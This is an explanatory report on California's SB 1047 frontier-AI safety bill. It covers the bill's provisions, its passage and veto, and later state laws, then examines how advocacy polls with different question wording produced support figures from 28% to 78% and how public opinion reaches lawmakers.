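# Public opinion, media and advocacy in the passage and veto of AI safety bills

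## How an AI safety bill becomes law or is vetoed

An AI safety bill aims to prevent large-scale harm, such as a biological attack or the disabling of a power grid, by putting legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify these "frontier models" by the amount of computation used to train them. The best-known AI safety bill is California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

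The bill drew polls, editorials, open letters and lobbying for most of the time it was under consideration. How much these could matter depended on who was deciding on the bill at the time. For long stretches that was a committee of about a dozen legislators, and at the end it was the governor alone.

### Authors, sponsors and endorsers

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill and carries it through is its author. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that the sponsor is the person or group that brought the idea or the wording to the author. The official definition, in the California State Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms*, is whoever "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage", which could include a legislator but in practice usually means an outside organisation. In Congress, New York and Illinois, the sponsor is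 the legislator whose name is on the bill.

SB 1047's three sponsoring organisations were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Three other senators added their names to the bill as coauthors to signal support.

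An endorser of a bill has no formal standing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work led to modern AI, endorsed SB 1047, as did Elon Musk. A sponsoring organisation, by contrast, helps write the bill and is normally consulted when the author considers conceding some of its provisions.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices when training began. The bill's definition of a computing cluster required a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6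 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days.

The bill would also have applied to some models made by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on additional data. The new model would have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 1 January 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would have set both computation thresholds by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which were set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation, so it could not have extended the law to a model that was cheap to train, however dangerous it thought the model was.

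The harm that all of this aimed to prevent had its own definition. A "critical harm" was one of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives precise instructions for;
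- mass casualties, or damage on the same scale, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also excluded harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the damage.

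Much of a developer's work would have come before training began. The developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, a requirement that people came to call the kill switch. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every running copy that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran on their own machines. The developer would also have had to consider whether shutting the model down might disrupt critical infrastructure.

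The bill also called for a written safety and security protocol setting out how the developer would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

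The bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The general standard was "reasonable care". Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that negligence law already requires this of AI developers. They read the bill as mostly spelling out an existing duty, although it would also have given the state new power to act against a company that refused to test.

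From 1 January 2026, developers would have needed a yearly audit by an independent auditor. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign a statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model acting without a user's request. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and set up planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

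The bill gave enforcement to the attorney general. Fining a developer required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, which is about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. The attorney general could also ask a court for an order against a developer, and the bill did not require harm to have occurred first.

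### From introduction to the last vote

California's legislature has 40 senators and 80 Assembly members. A legislator sends an idea to the legislature's lawyers, who draft the bill, and then introduces it in his or her own house. According to the California Energy Commission's overview, 30 days must normally pass before anyone can act on it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's bill history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists 9 March as the first date the Senate could act on it.

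Each house's Rules Committee then assigns the bill to policy committees, and the bill needs a majority of a committee's members to move on. Before the hearing, the committee's staff write an analysis that typically lists the organisations on either side, so members can see who has sent letters of support or opposition before they vote. Witnesses can also testify for and against the bill. SB 1047 cleared the Senate's Judiciary Committee on 2 April and its Governmental Organization Committee on 23 April. In the Assembly, it cleared Privacy and Consumer Protection on 18 June and Judiciary on 2 July.

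A bill that costs money must also pass the appropriations committee of each house, which is likely to place it in the suspense file, a holding list for bills whose cost reaches a set threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26 set that threshold at an impact of $50,000 in any year on the state's General Fund or on private funds. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules* set it at $150,000 from any source. These thresholds are low enough that almost any serious regulatory bill would probably exceed both.

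The suspense file is important because a bill can fail there without any legislator having to argue against it in public. When the Assembly committee takes up a suspended bill for a vote only, it hears no testimony, and the bill's author need not attend. A bill with fiscal implications that misses the committee deadline dies unless it gets a waiver. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's suspense file on 6 May and came off on 16 May. It went onto the Assembly's on 7 August and came off, with amendments, on 15 August.

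On the floor, an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. These are majorities of each house's full membership, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting.

The Assembly had changed the bill, so the Senate had to vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. If the Senate had refused, the bill would have gone to a conference committee of three members from each house. The Senate concurred on 29 August by 30 votes to 9.

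Senator Scott Wiener's office published slightly different totals. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* lists the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* lists the last Senate vote as 29 to 9. The totals probably differ because one Assembly member switched and one senator added a vote after the count, when such changes could no longer affect the result.

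### What the amendments took out

SB 1047 went through ten amended versions between March and August. The analysis for its first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described a bill to create a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. In June the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed dropping the "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining that its model had no hazardous capabilities. That change made the bill stricter. According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, other June amendments narrowed the bill to very large models and responded to open-source developers' objection that they could not shut down models already in other people's hands.

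The amendments that Wiener accepted on 15 August mostly weakened the bill. They removed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the criminal penalty for perjury in developers' statements to the state. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that they also changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to reasonable care. According to the supporters' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill also no longer named full shutdown or deletion of a model among the orders that a court could make.

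The final text kept an oversight body, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, inside the Government Operations Agency. The board would have had the power to approve or block the agency's regulations, including updates to the computation thresholds. The text also kept the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Some observers thought the August changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

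### Signature, veto and override

California's governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The usual limit is 12 days, but the governor has 30 days at the end of a session, when hundreds of bills arrive together (City of Cupertino, *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*). In 2024 that deadline was 30 September (Pillsbury, 2024). SB 1047 formally reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September, a month after the last legislative vote. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

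The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house (27 senators and 54 Assembly members). It has 60 days to act, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. It almost never tries, and Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates the last successful override of a vetoed bill to July 1979, when the legislature restored a measure restricting the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. Some accounts give 1980 instead because legislators overrode a line-item veto that February, restoring a single piece of spending the governor had struck out.

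The California legislature has long gone without overriding a veto, even though many vetoed bills passed with enough votes to do so. CalMatters (2024) found that nearly all of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with more than two-thirds support. The political scientist Dan Schnur told the outlet that legislators avoid overrides out of party loyalty and self-protection, since a governor who has lost an override tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted against him. SB 1047 had less support than most of the vetoed bills. Its last Senate vote exceeded two-thirds by three votes, but its Assembly vote fell six short, so an override would have required more votes as well as members willing to defy the governor. The legislature never voted on overriding the veto.

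### The bills that followed

With an override out of reach, a legislator whose bill is vetoed can only introduce a new one. Wiener wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which imposes similar duties, became law in December 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which, according to WTOP, resembles both laws but also requires an annual third-party audit.

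The California bills of September 2026 also include SB 813, which began as a proposal for private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, which began as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it that July. The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state law.

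## How polls on the same bill gave opposite answers

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 in at least seven surveys between May and September 2024, and support ranged from 28% to 78%. All seven were advocacy polls, meaning that a group with a stake in the answer paid for or ran the survey.

Supporters of regulation commissioned or ran six of the polls. The first, in May, was David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). According to The American Prospect, it was commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran four more. It published its July results in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and its early August results in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. The American Prospect reported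 a result from the third at the end of August. AIPI wrote the questions for its September poll with a critic of the bill, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, and announced the poll in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. That same month, the polling firm YouGov interviewed voters across the country for another of the bill's backers, Economic Security Project Action, whose *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gives the results.

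For the remaining poll, the firm Bold Decision interviewed Californians in August and found more opposition to the bill than support (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, promoted the results as the legislature neared its final votes.

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample and margin of error | What respondents read about the bill | Result |
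|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 | Safety tests before release, reasonable safeguards, accountability to the attorney general; no opposing arguments | 77% support |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm; arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose, 22% not sure |
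| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | The release has no wording for the main question | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt), promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.1 | A new state agency, fines on "small startup companies", firms leaving the state; no supporting arguments | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
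| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | Released in late August | California; size not in the report | Same opening sentence as in July | 70% support |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | Almost the same text as David Binder Research | 78% support, 12% oppose, 10% not sure |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board, lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

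### How much of the gap could be chance

A poll has a margin of error because pollsters interview only some of the voters. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin at the usual 95% level is at most 0.98/√n, or 3.1 percentage points for Bold Decision's 1,005 respondents. The margin on the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For David Binder Research and Bold Decision, it is √(3.5² + 3.09²), or about 4.7 points. The gap between 77% and 28% is 49 points, more than ten times that margin.

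Support for the bill in California held up over the summer. AIPI found 65% support four days before Bold Decision began interviewing, and 70% a few weeks later. David Binder Research and Bold Decision both polled likely voters in the state. David Binder Research used phones as well as the internet and offered interviews in Spanish, but those differences probably account for no more than a few points of the 49-point gap between the two polls. The most likely explanation for the rest is the questions they asked.

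AIPI's own polls also call for some caution. The rise from 59% to 65% is smaller than the two polls' combined margin of error, which is about 7 points. A margin of 5.2 points is wide for 1,000 people. A simple random sample of about 355 would have the same margin, probably because AIPI weighted the answers heavily, counting some more than others to make up for groups that were scarce in the sample. Between July and early August, support for individual parts of the bill also rose by nine or ten points: from 74% to 83% for required safety measures, from 73% to 82% for an emergency shutdown capability, and from 70% to 80% for developers' liability. It would be surprising if four weeks of argument had raised them all so evenly. A change in the panel, or in how AIPI offered the "not sure" option, seems likelier.

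### The same question twice

David Binder Research and YouGov described the bill in nearly the same words. Both told respondents that companies would have to test the most powerful AI systems before release, add reasonable safeguards if the tests pointed to catastrophic harm, and answer to the attorney general if they failed to do so. Both gave the same examples of harm: disruption of the financial system, a power-grid shutdown and biological weapons. YouGov added only an introduction saying that the legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national effects.

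One firm polled Californians in May and the other polled the whole country in September, but support was nearly the same, at 77% and 78%, with 55% and 54% in strong support. In those four months the legislature had amended the bill repeatedly and removed its proposed regulator. Economic Security Project Action's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), presented the national result as an echo of the California one. The national result only weakly confirms the California one, because both samples read the same favourable paragraph and could be expected to react similarly.

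The 80% in that headline came from a second question, which asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill. YouGov offered no "not sure" option, and respondents split 80% to 20%. On the first question, they had split 78% to 12%, with 10% unsure. If nobody with an opinion switched sides, two of those 10 points went to signing and eight to rejection. Forcing a choice barely raised support, but it meant the headline figure didn't show that some respondents had been unsure. Fortune (2024) repeated a figure of nearly 80% in its report on the veto.

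AIPI had asked Californians in July whether Newsom should sign the bill, and did offer "not sure" as an answer. It found 52% for signing, 14% for a veto and 34% unsure. Among those who chose a side, 79% wanted Newsom to sign, almost exactly YouGov's figure. So two groups could publish headlines of 80% and 52% when the balance of opinion was about the same.

### The Chamber's question and the text of the bill

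Bold Decision's question included several claims about SB 1047. A fair comparison uses the version of the bill that was current on 9–12 August, which LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, dates to 3 July.

The question began by describing "a new California state regulatory agency" that would "determine how AI models can be developed". The July text created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within an existing agency. The division would have issued guidance and standards, reviewed developers' yearly certifications, charged fees and updated the definition of a covered model. Developers would have had to consider its guidance, but it would have had no power to license a model or stop a training run, so it was an exaggeration to say that it would "determine" how models could be developed.

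The first half of the question was soon out of date. On 15 August, three days after interviewing ended, Wiener agreed to remove the division. It was no longer in the bill when the Chamber promoted the poll shortly before the Assembly's vote on 28 August, although the bill did include a separate oversight board.

The poll question then mentioned "small startup companies" and fines of tens of millions of dollars. The amount was about right for a repeat violation, but a company that can spend over $100 million on one training run is not a small startup.

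The July text also covered fine-tuned models, without the minimum cost that the final bill set for them, so smaller firms might have come under it that way. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with the required 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million, which is still beyond most startups. But computation gets cheaper, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have changed the required number of operations. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a permanent $10 million minimum among the changes Wiener then made to protect open-source developers.

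The least accurate phrase in the question was that companies would pay these fines "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats". The bill itself set out the companies' duties, and the attorney general would have enforced them, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. The attorney general would have had to win a civil case before a company paid anything.

The American Prospect's rebuttal to the Chamber, in turn, described enforcement as milder than it was when the interviews took place. It said the attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, but that limit on fines came with the August amendments. Under the July text, a court could have fined a developer for breaching its duties from 2026 onwards even if no harm had followed.

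The last claim was that "some say" regulation like this would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Opponents did say this, and because it is a prediction, the bill's text cannot show whether it is true. But the poll did not mention that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its head office out of the state.

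Chamber spokeswoman Denise Davis told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. The July text mentions startups once, in a finding that the state should make computing power accessible to them. Bold Decision's question did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm, the shutdown requirement or the $100 million threshold, so respondents could not have learned from it that the bill was about safety.

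The order of the questions probably mattered too. Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then immediately asked for their view of SB 1047 "given everything you just read". According to Rosenblatt's summary, voters expressed "great concern" that the bill would hamper innovation and cost jobs. None of the five questions published with the summary asked about such a concern, and the idea came from the pollster's own wording.

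### Whether it was a push poll

Wiener called the Chamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Pollsters use "push poll" more narrowly. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) describes push polls as political telemarketing disguised as research. The callers want to spread a message and have little interest in the answers. According to Insights Association's *Push polls*, the calls typically last 30 to 60 seconds, include a few leading questions and go to many thousands of people.

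Bold Decision interviewed about a thousand people and published percentages and a margin of error. Its survey was not a push poll in the strict sense, which poses as a survey in order to sway voters, because misleading a thousand people could not shift opinion across a state as large as California. Roll Call (2017) had objected to the same misuse of the term for a survey of 341 likely voters in Virginia, which a conservative group had openly commissioned to test its messages.

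Testing messages is legitimate research that tells a campaign which arguments work, and the Insights Association accepts that serious surveys may contain loaded or even incorrect statements for that purpose. Such a survey measures how people respond to the argument, but the Chamber presented the result as voters' opinion of SB 1047. The American Prospect also reported that the poll reached Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber had published the full results, so the newsletter's first readers could not check the wording. This was more likely to mislead those readers than the thousand respondents.

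### What the supporters' questions left out

The description that David Binder Research and YouGov used was mostly accurate, but it contained almost nothing that a developer might object to. Respondents read that a company could be "held accountable" by the attorney general, but not how large the fines could be. The description also omitted outside audits, the state body that would oversee the law, and the duty of cloud-computing companies to identify large customers. David Binder Research did not mention the perjury penalty either, which stayed in the bill until August.

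The two firms also described the main duty as adding reasonable safeguards and left out the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Neither gave respondents any of the opponents' arguments about open-source software, small developers or companies leaving the state.

AIPI's July question included opponents' arguments, which makes it much fairer than Bold Decision's. But one of those arguments was that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering", which is more of an accusation than a reason to oppose a law. AIPI also described the bill as creating liability when a model caused catastrophic harm, although the July text allowed fines without any harm. The question may also have reduced support for the bill by mentioning the worry about small developers but not the $100 million threshold, which would have answered much of it.

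AIPI was less careful in its publicity than in its questionnaire. Its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* called 59% support "an overwhelming majority". In describing its mission, AIPI says it wants both to gauge and to shape public opinion.

The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball is the best of the seven. Its main question listed protocols, audits, certification, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It first gave the opponents' argument that the bill would hurt open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, in wording that a real opponent had helped write. Respondents still supported the bill by 62% to 25%. Their support narrowed to 54% against 28% after they considered a longer set of arguments, and the lead narrowed again when AIPI named prominent people and groups on each side. But the main question left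 out the fines and the claim about lost jobs, the two points that Bold Decision had pressed hardest.

### Opinions formed on the spot

A question can only move answers this far if many respondents have no settled opinion. Few Californians are likely to have followed the amendments to a bill about AI training runs. Neither AIPI's July questionnaire nor the questions that Bold Decision and YouGov published asked whether people had heard of SB 1047. Bold Decision asked instead how much they had heard about AI in general, and 87% said "a lot" or "some". People who first hear of a bill in a survey usually answer anyway, and they have to base their answer on what the pollster has just told them.

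AIPI's July poll shows that people held these views loosely. After reading the description and the arguments, 59% supported the bill and 22% were not sure. When the same survey later asked whether state legislators should vote for it, 47% said yes and 38% were not sure. AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" option, and 60% called it just right. Some of them were presumably among the 38% who were not sure how legislators should vote.

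The August amendments provide another test of how much voters cared about the bill's details. In early August, AIPI asked about changes that the AI company Anthropic wanted. Respondents rejected them, favoring state enforcement of safety standards before any harm occurred by 69% to 17% and keeping the Frontier Model Division by 56% to 16%. Ten days later, Wiener removed the division and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. Support for the bill was 65% before the amendments and 62% in the September poll with Ball, a difference well within the combined margin of about 6 points. The comparison is rough because the two questions may have differed in wording. But if voters had cared much about those provisions, support should have fallen noticeably. People seem to have backed the general idea of safety rules for powerful AI, regardless of the bill's version.

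Pollsters also got opposite answers on whether California should regulate AI. Bold Decision asked whether AI safety policy was best addressed at the federal or the state level, and 51% chose federal against 25% for state. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said it should, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act. The same people could have given both answers, since they might prefer a national law but want a state law if there is no national one. In a later national poll, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI.

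One-sided arguments work so well because people find good arguments on both sides persuasive. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 American adults on proposals to regulate AI, showed them arguments for and against, and asked how convincing each argument was. Between 59% and 69% were convinced by the arguments against testing and auditing rules, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, and between 77% and 84% by the arguments in favour. A pollster who shows people only one set of arguments can therefore expect most of them to find it convincing.

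Most respondents probably already leaned towards regulating AI before they heard of SB 1047. David Binder Research gave only favourable information and found 77% support, which rose to 82% after it told respondents more about the bill's main provisions. Bold Decision gave only unfavourable information, some of it wrong, and found 46% opposition. If respondents had had no prior leaning, the unfavourable question should have produced about as much opposition as the favourable one produced support.

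### Surveys with no bill to pass or stop

Surveys by researchers outside the SB 1047 campaign also found that leaning. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,601 California adults in summer 2025 for the *Carnegie California AI Survey*. Of these, 77% wanted the government to require AI companies to run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. A majority (53%) strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and only 3% strongly disagreed. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to strongly agree (60% to 46%).

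The 77% matches the figure David Binder Research got a year earlier, which suggests that the sponsoring organisation's poll fairly measured support for the principle of safety testing. It was a poorer measure of support for the bill, because people who approve of a principle have not yet heard what it will cost or who will enforce it. In the same survey, 70% said that AI was important to the country's economic growth, a widely held belief that the bill's opponents could appeal to.

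Klaus and colleagues also found that Californians worried more about privacy, spam and fraud than about the dangers at the centre of SB 1047. Asked about their greatest concerns, 72% chose loss of privacy, 65% chose spam or fraud, 56% chose loss of human control, and 38% chose the use of AI to build or obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons. On several questions about AI in government, between a fifth and a third of respondents said they did not know.

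The Maryland survey is the best evidence that support can last after people hear opposing arguments. Experts from both sides of the debate checked the briefings and arguments beforehand. After hearing them, 79% of respondents, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, favoured making AI programs pass a government test before use. The Program for Public Consultation had found 81% support in March 2024, and the results would probably have differed more if people had made up their answers on the spot.

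Unlike SB 1047, the proposal applied to programs that make decisions about people's lives, in areas such as health care, hiring and criminal justice. The tests would check for bias, illegality and security flaws. The proposal was stricter in one respect, because the government would do the testing, which SB 1047 left to developers. People may find it easier to support rules about rejected job applications than rules to stop an AI system from one day disabling a power grid.

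For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and had to choose one from each pair, which forced them to make trade-offs. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

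Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. But in 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The result implies that in the other pairs, people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

That is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than 77% or 80%. It is also close to the support AIPI found for SB 1047 when it gave respondents both sides' arguments. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare in seven countries, not frontier models in California. Still, both results suggest that a sizeable minority will choose innovation when it has to give something up for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people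 with high incomes, higher education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others.

These surveys and the September poll make it fairly safe to say that more Californians would have supported SB 1047 than opposed it after a short, fair description. Support would probably have been around 60%, and many of those supporters would have had no opinion about the bill beforehand.

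### How to read a poll on a bill

The full questionnaire, including the questions that came before the one in the headline, is the most useful thing to look for. The wording should match the bill's text at the time of the interviews and still match it when someone cites the result, because bills can change a great deal in the last weeks of a session. Another useful check is whether a supporter and an opponent would both recognise the bill from the description.

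The sample matters when a poll is meant to influence a particular politician, and most of the registered voters in YouGov's national poll could not vote in a California election. If one poll offered a "not sure" option and another did not, the fair comparison is between support and opposition among people who took a side, with the unsure reported separately.

It also helps to check a poll for signs of salience, which is how much the issue counts when people judge politicians. In AIPI's July poll, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference.

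Advocacy groups have continued to poll on AI safety laws. In May 2026, Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) announced a survey by Public Policy Polling in the California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress. According to the group, a majority of voters there opposed his efforts to weaken protections against catastrophic risks from AI. Obernolte's supporters would probably not say his proposals weaken anything, so the first thing to check is whether the survey question used the word "weaken".

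## When public opinion moves lawmakers

About 60% of Californians would probably have backed SB 1047 after a short, fair description, but 120 legislators and the governor decided whether it became law. Public opinion could change what those officials did only if voters held a view and the officials knew what it was, expected voters to reward or punish them over it, and acted on that expectation.

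Public opinion can fail to affect legislation at every step. Voters may have no opinion until a pollster gives them a description to react to. Lawmakers may misjudge what voters think, often because the people who contact them aren't typical voters. Lawmakers who judge correctly may still not expect to lose votes over the issue, because people choose candidates for other reasons. Those who do worry about voters may worry more about donors or party leaders. Even if lawmakers pass the bill, the governor may veto it.

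Lawmakers can also agree with the public for reasons of their own. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 500 or so in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. These officials do not vote on state bills, but state legislators may well have changed their minds in the same way over the same period. It is therefore hard to tell whether legislators who pass a popular AI bill followed the voters or reached the same conclusion separately.

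### How often majorities get their way

Political scientists have measured how often state law matches what most people in the state want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated support in every state for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, health care and law enforcement. National polls include too few people from small states to do this directly, so Lax and Phillips used the polls to estimate how opinion varied with demographic traits and where people lived, then weighted the results by the make-up of each state's population.

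They found that states were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, but that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose states adopted a policy only once support passed 65%. Opinion would then matter a great deal, but a 60% majority would lose every time. Support for SB 1047 was around 60%, so on this evidence its defeat was not unusual. Lax and Phillips also found that law matched opinion more often on issues that got more public attention. None of the 39 policies they studied concerned AI.

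Gilens and Page (2014) reached a bleaker conclusion about the federal government in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They collected 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it.

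Gilens and Page found that support from middle-income people seemed to predict what the government did when considered alone, but its estimated effect fell almost to zero once they controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 45% of the proposals that four-fifths of affluent people supported, and about 18% of those that only one-fifth supported.

The main problem with this result is that the two income groups usually wanted the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence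 of average citizens when the two groups' preferences are so closely correlated. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, added that a government following only the affluent would still give the middle-income group most of what it wanted.

These replies weaken the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but they do little to change the estimated influence of interest groups. The finding about interest groups is probably more important for AI safety. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes also favoured safety, but less strongly than others did. The disagreement between most voters and the companies that opposed SB 1047 was much larger.

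To explain when companies win such disagreements, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2010) compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated corporate takeovers. Senior managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, as long as voters paid little attention. Politicians relied on the managers' expertise, and much of the work took place in informal committees with few outsiders. When the public paid attention to an issue, as it did with executive pay, these advantages counted for less because politicians had to consider voters' reactions.

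Culpepper's evidence comes from a few countries and one main area of law, so it doesn't establish how much public attention is needed to move lawmakers. But it suggests that a company's influence over an AI safety bill depends partly on whether voters are paying attention. Few voters followed SB 1047 in 2024, even though researchers, investors and technology companies argued loudly about it.

### What lawmakers think voters want

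Lawmakers can badly misjudge public opinion in their own districts. Broockman and Skovron (2018, *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*) surveyed 3,765 state legislators and legislative candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked each politician what share of people in their district supported various policies, then compared the answers with estimates from polls. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative positions on the nine issues studied, with Republicans overestimating it most. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were more likely than others to contact their legislators.

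If the same bias applied to AI, lawmakers would underestimate support for regulation. Nobody has shown that it does, and AI did not become a clearly partisan subject until recently, if it has at all. But the explanation based on who contacts lawmakers fits AI safety bills quite well. A company with a lobbyist in Sacramento will contact a legislator about a bill on AI training, while a voter who mildly approves of the bill will not.

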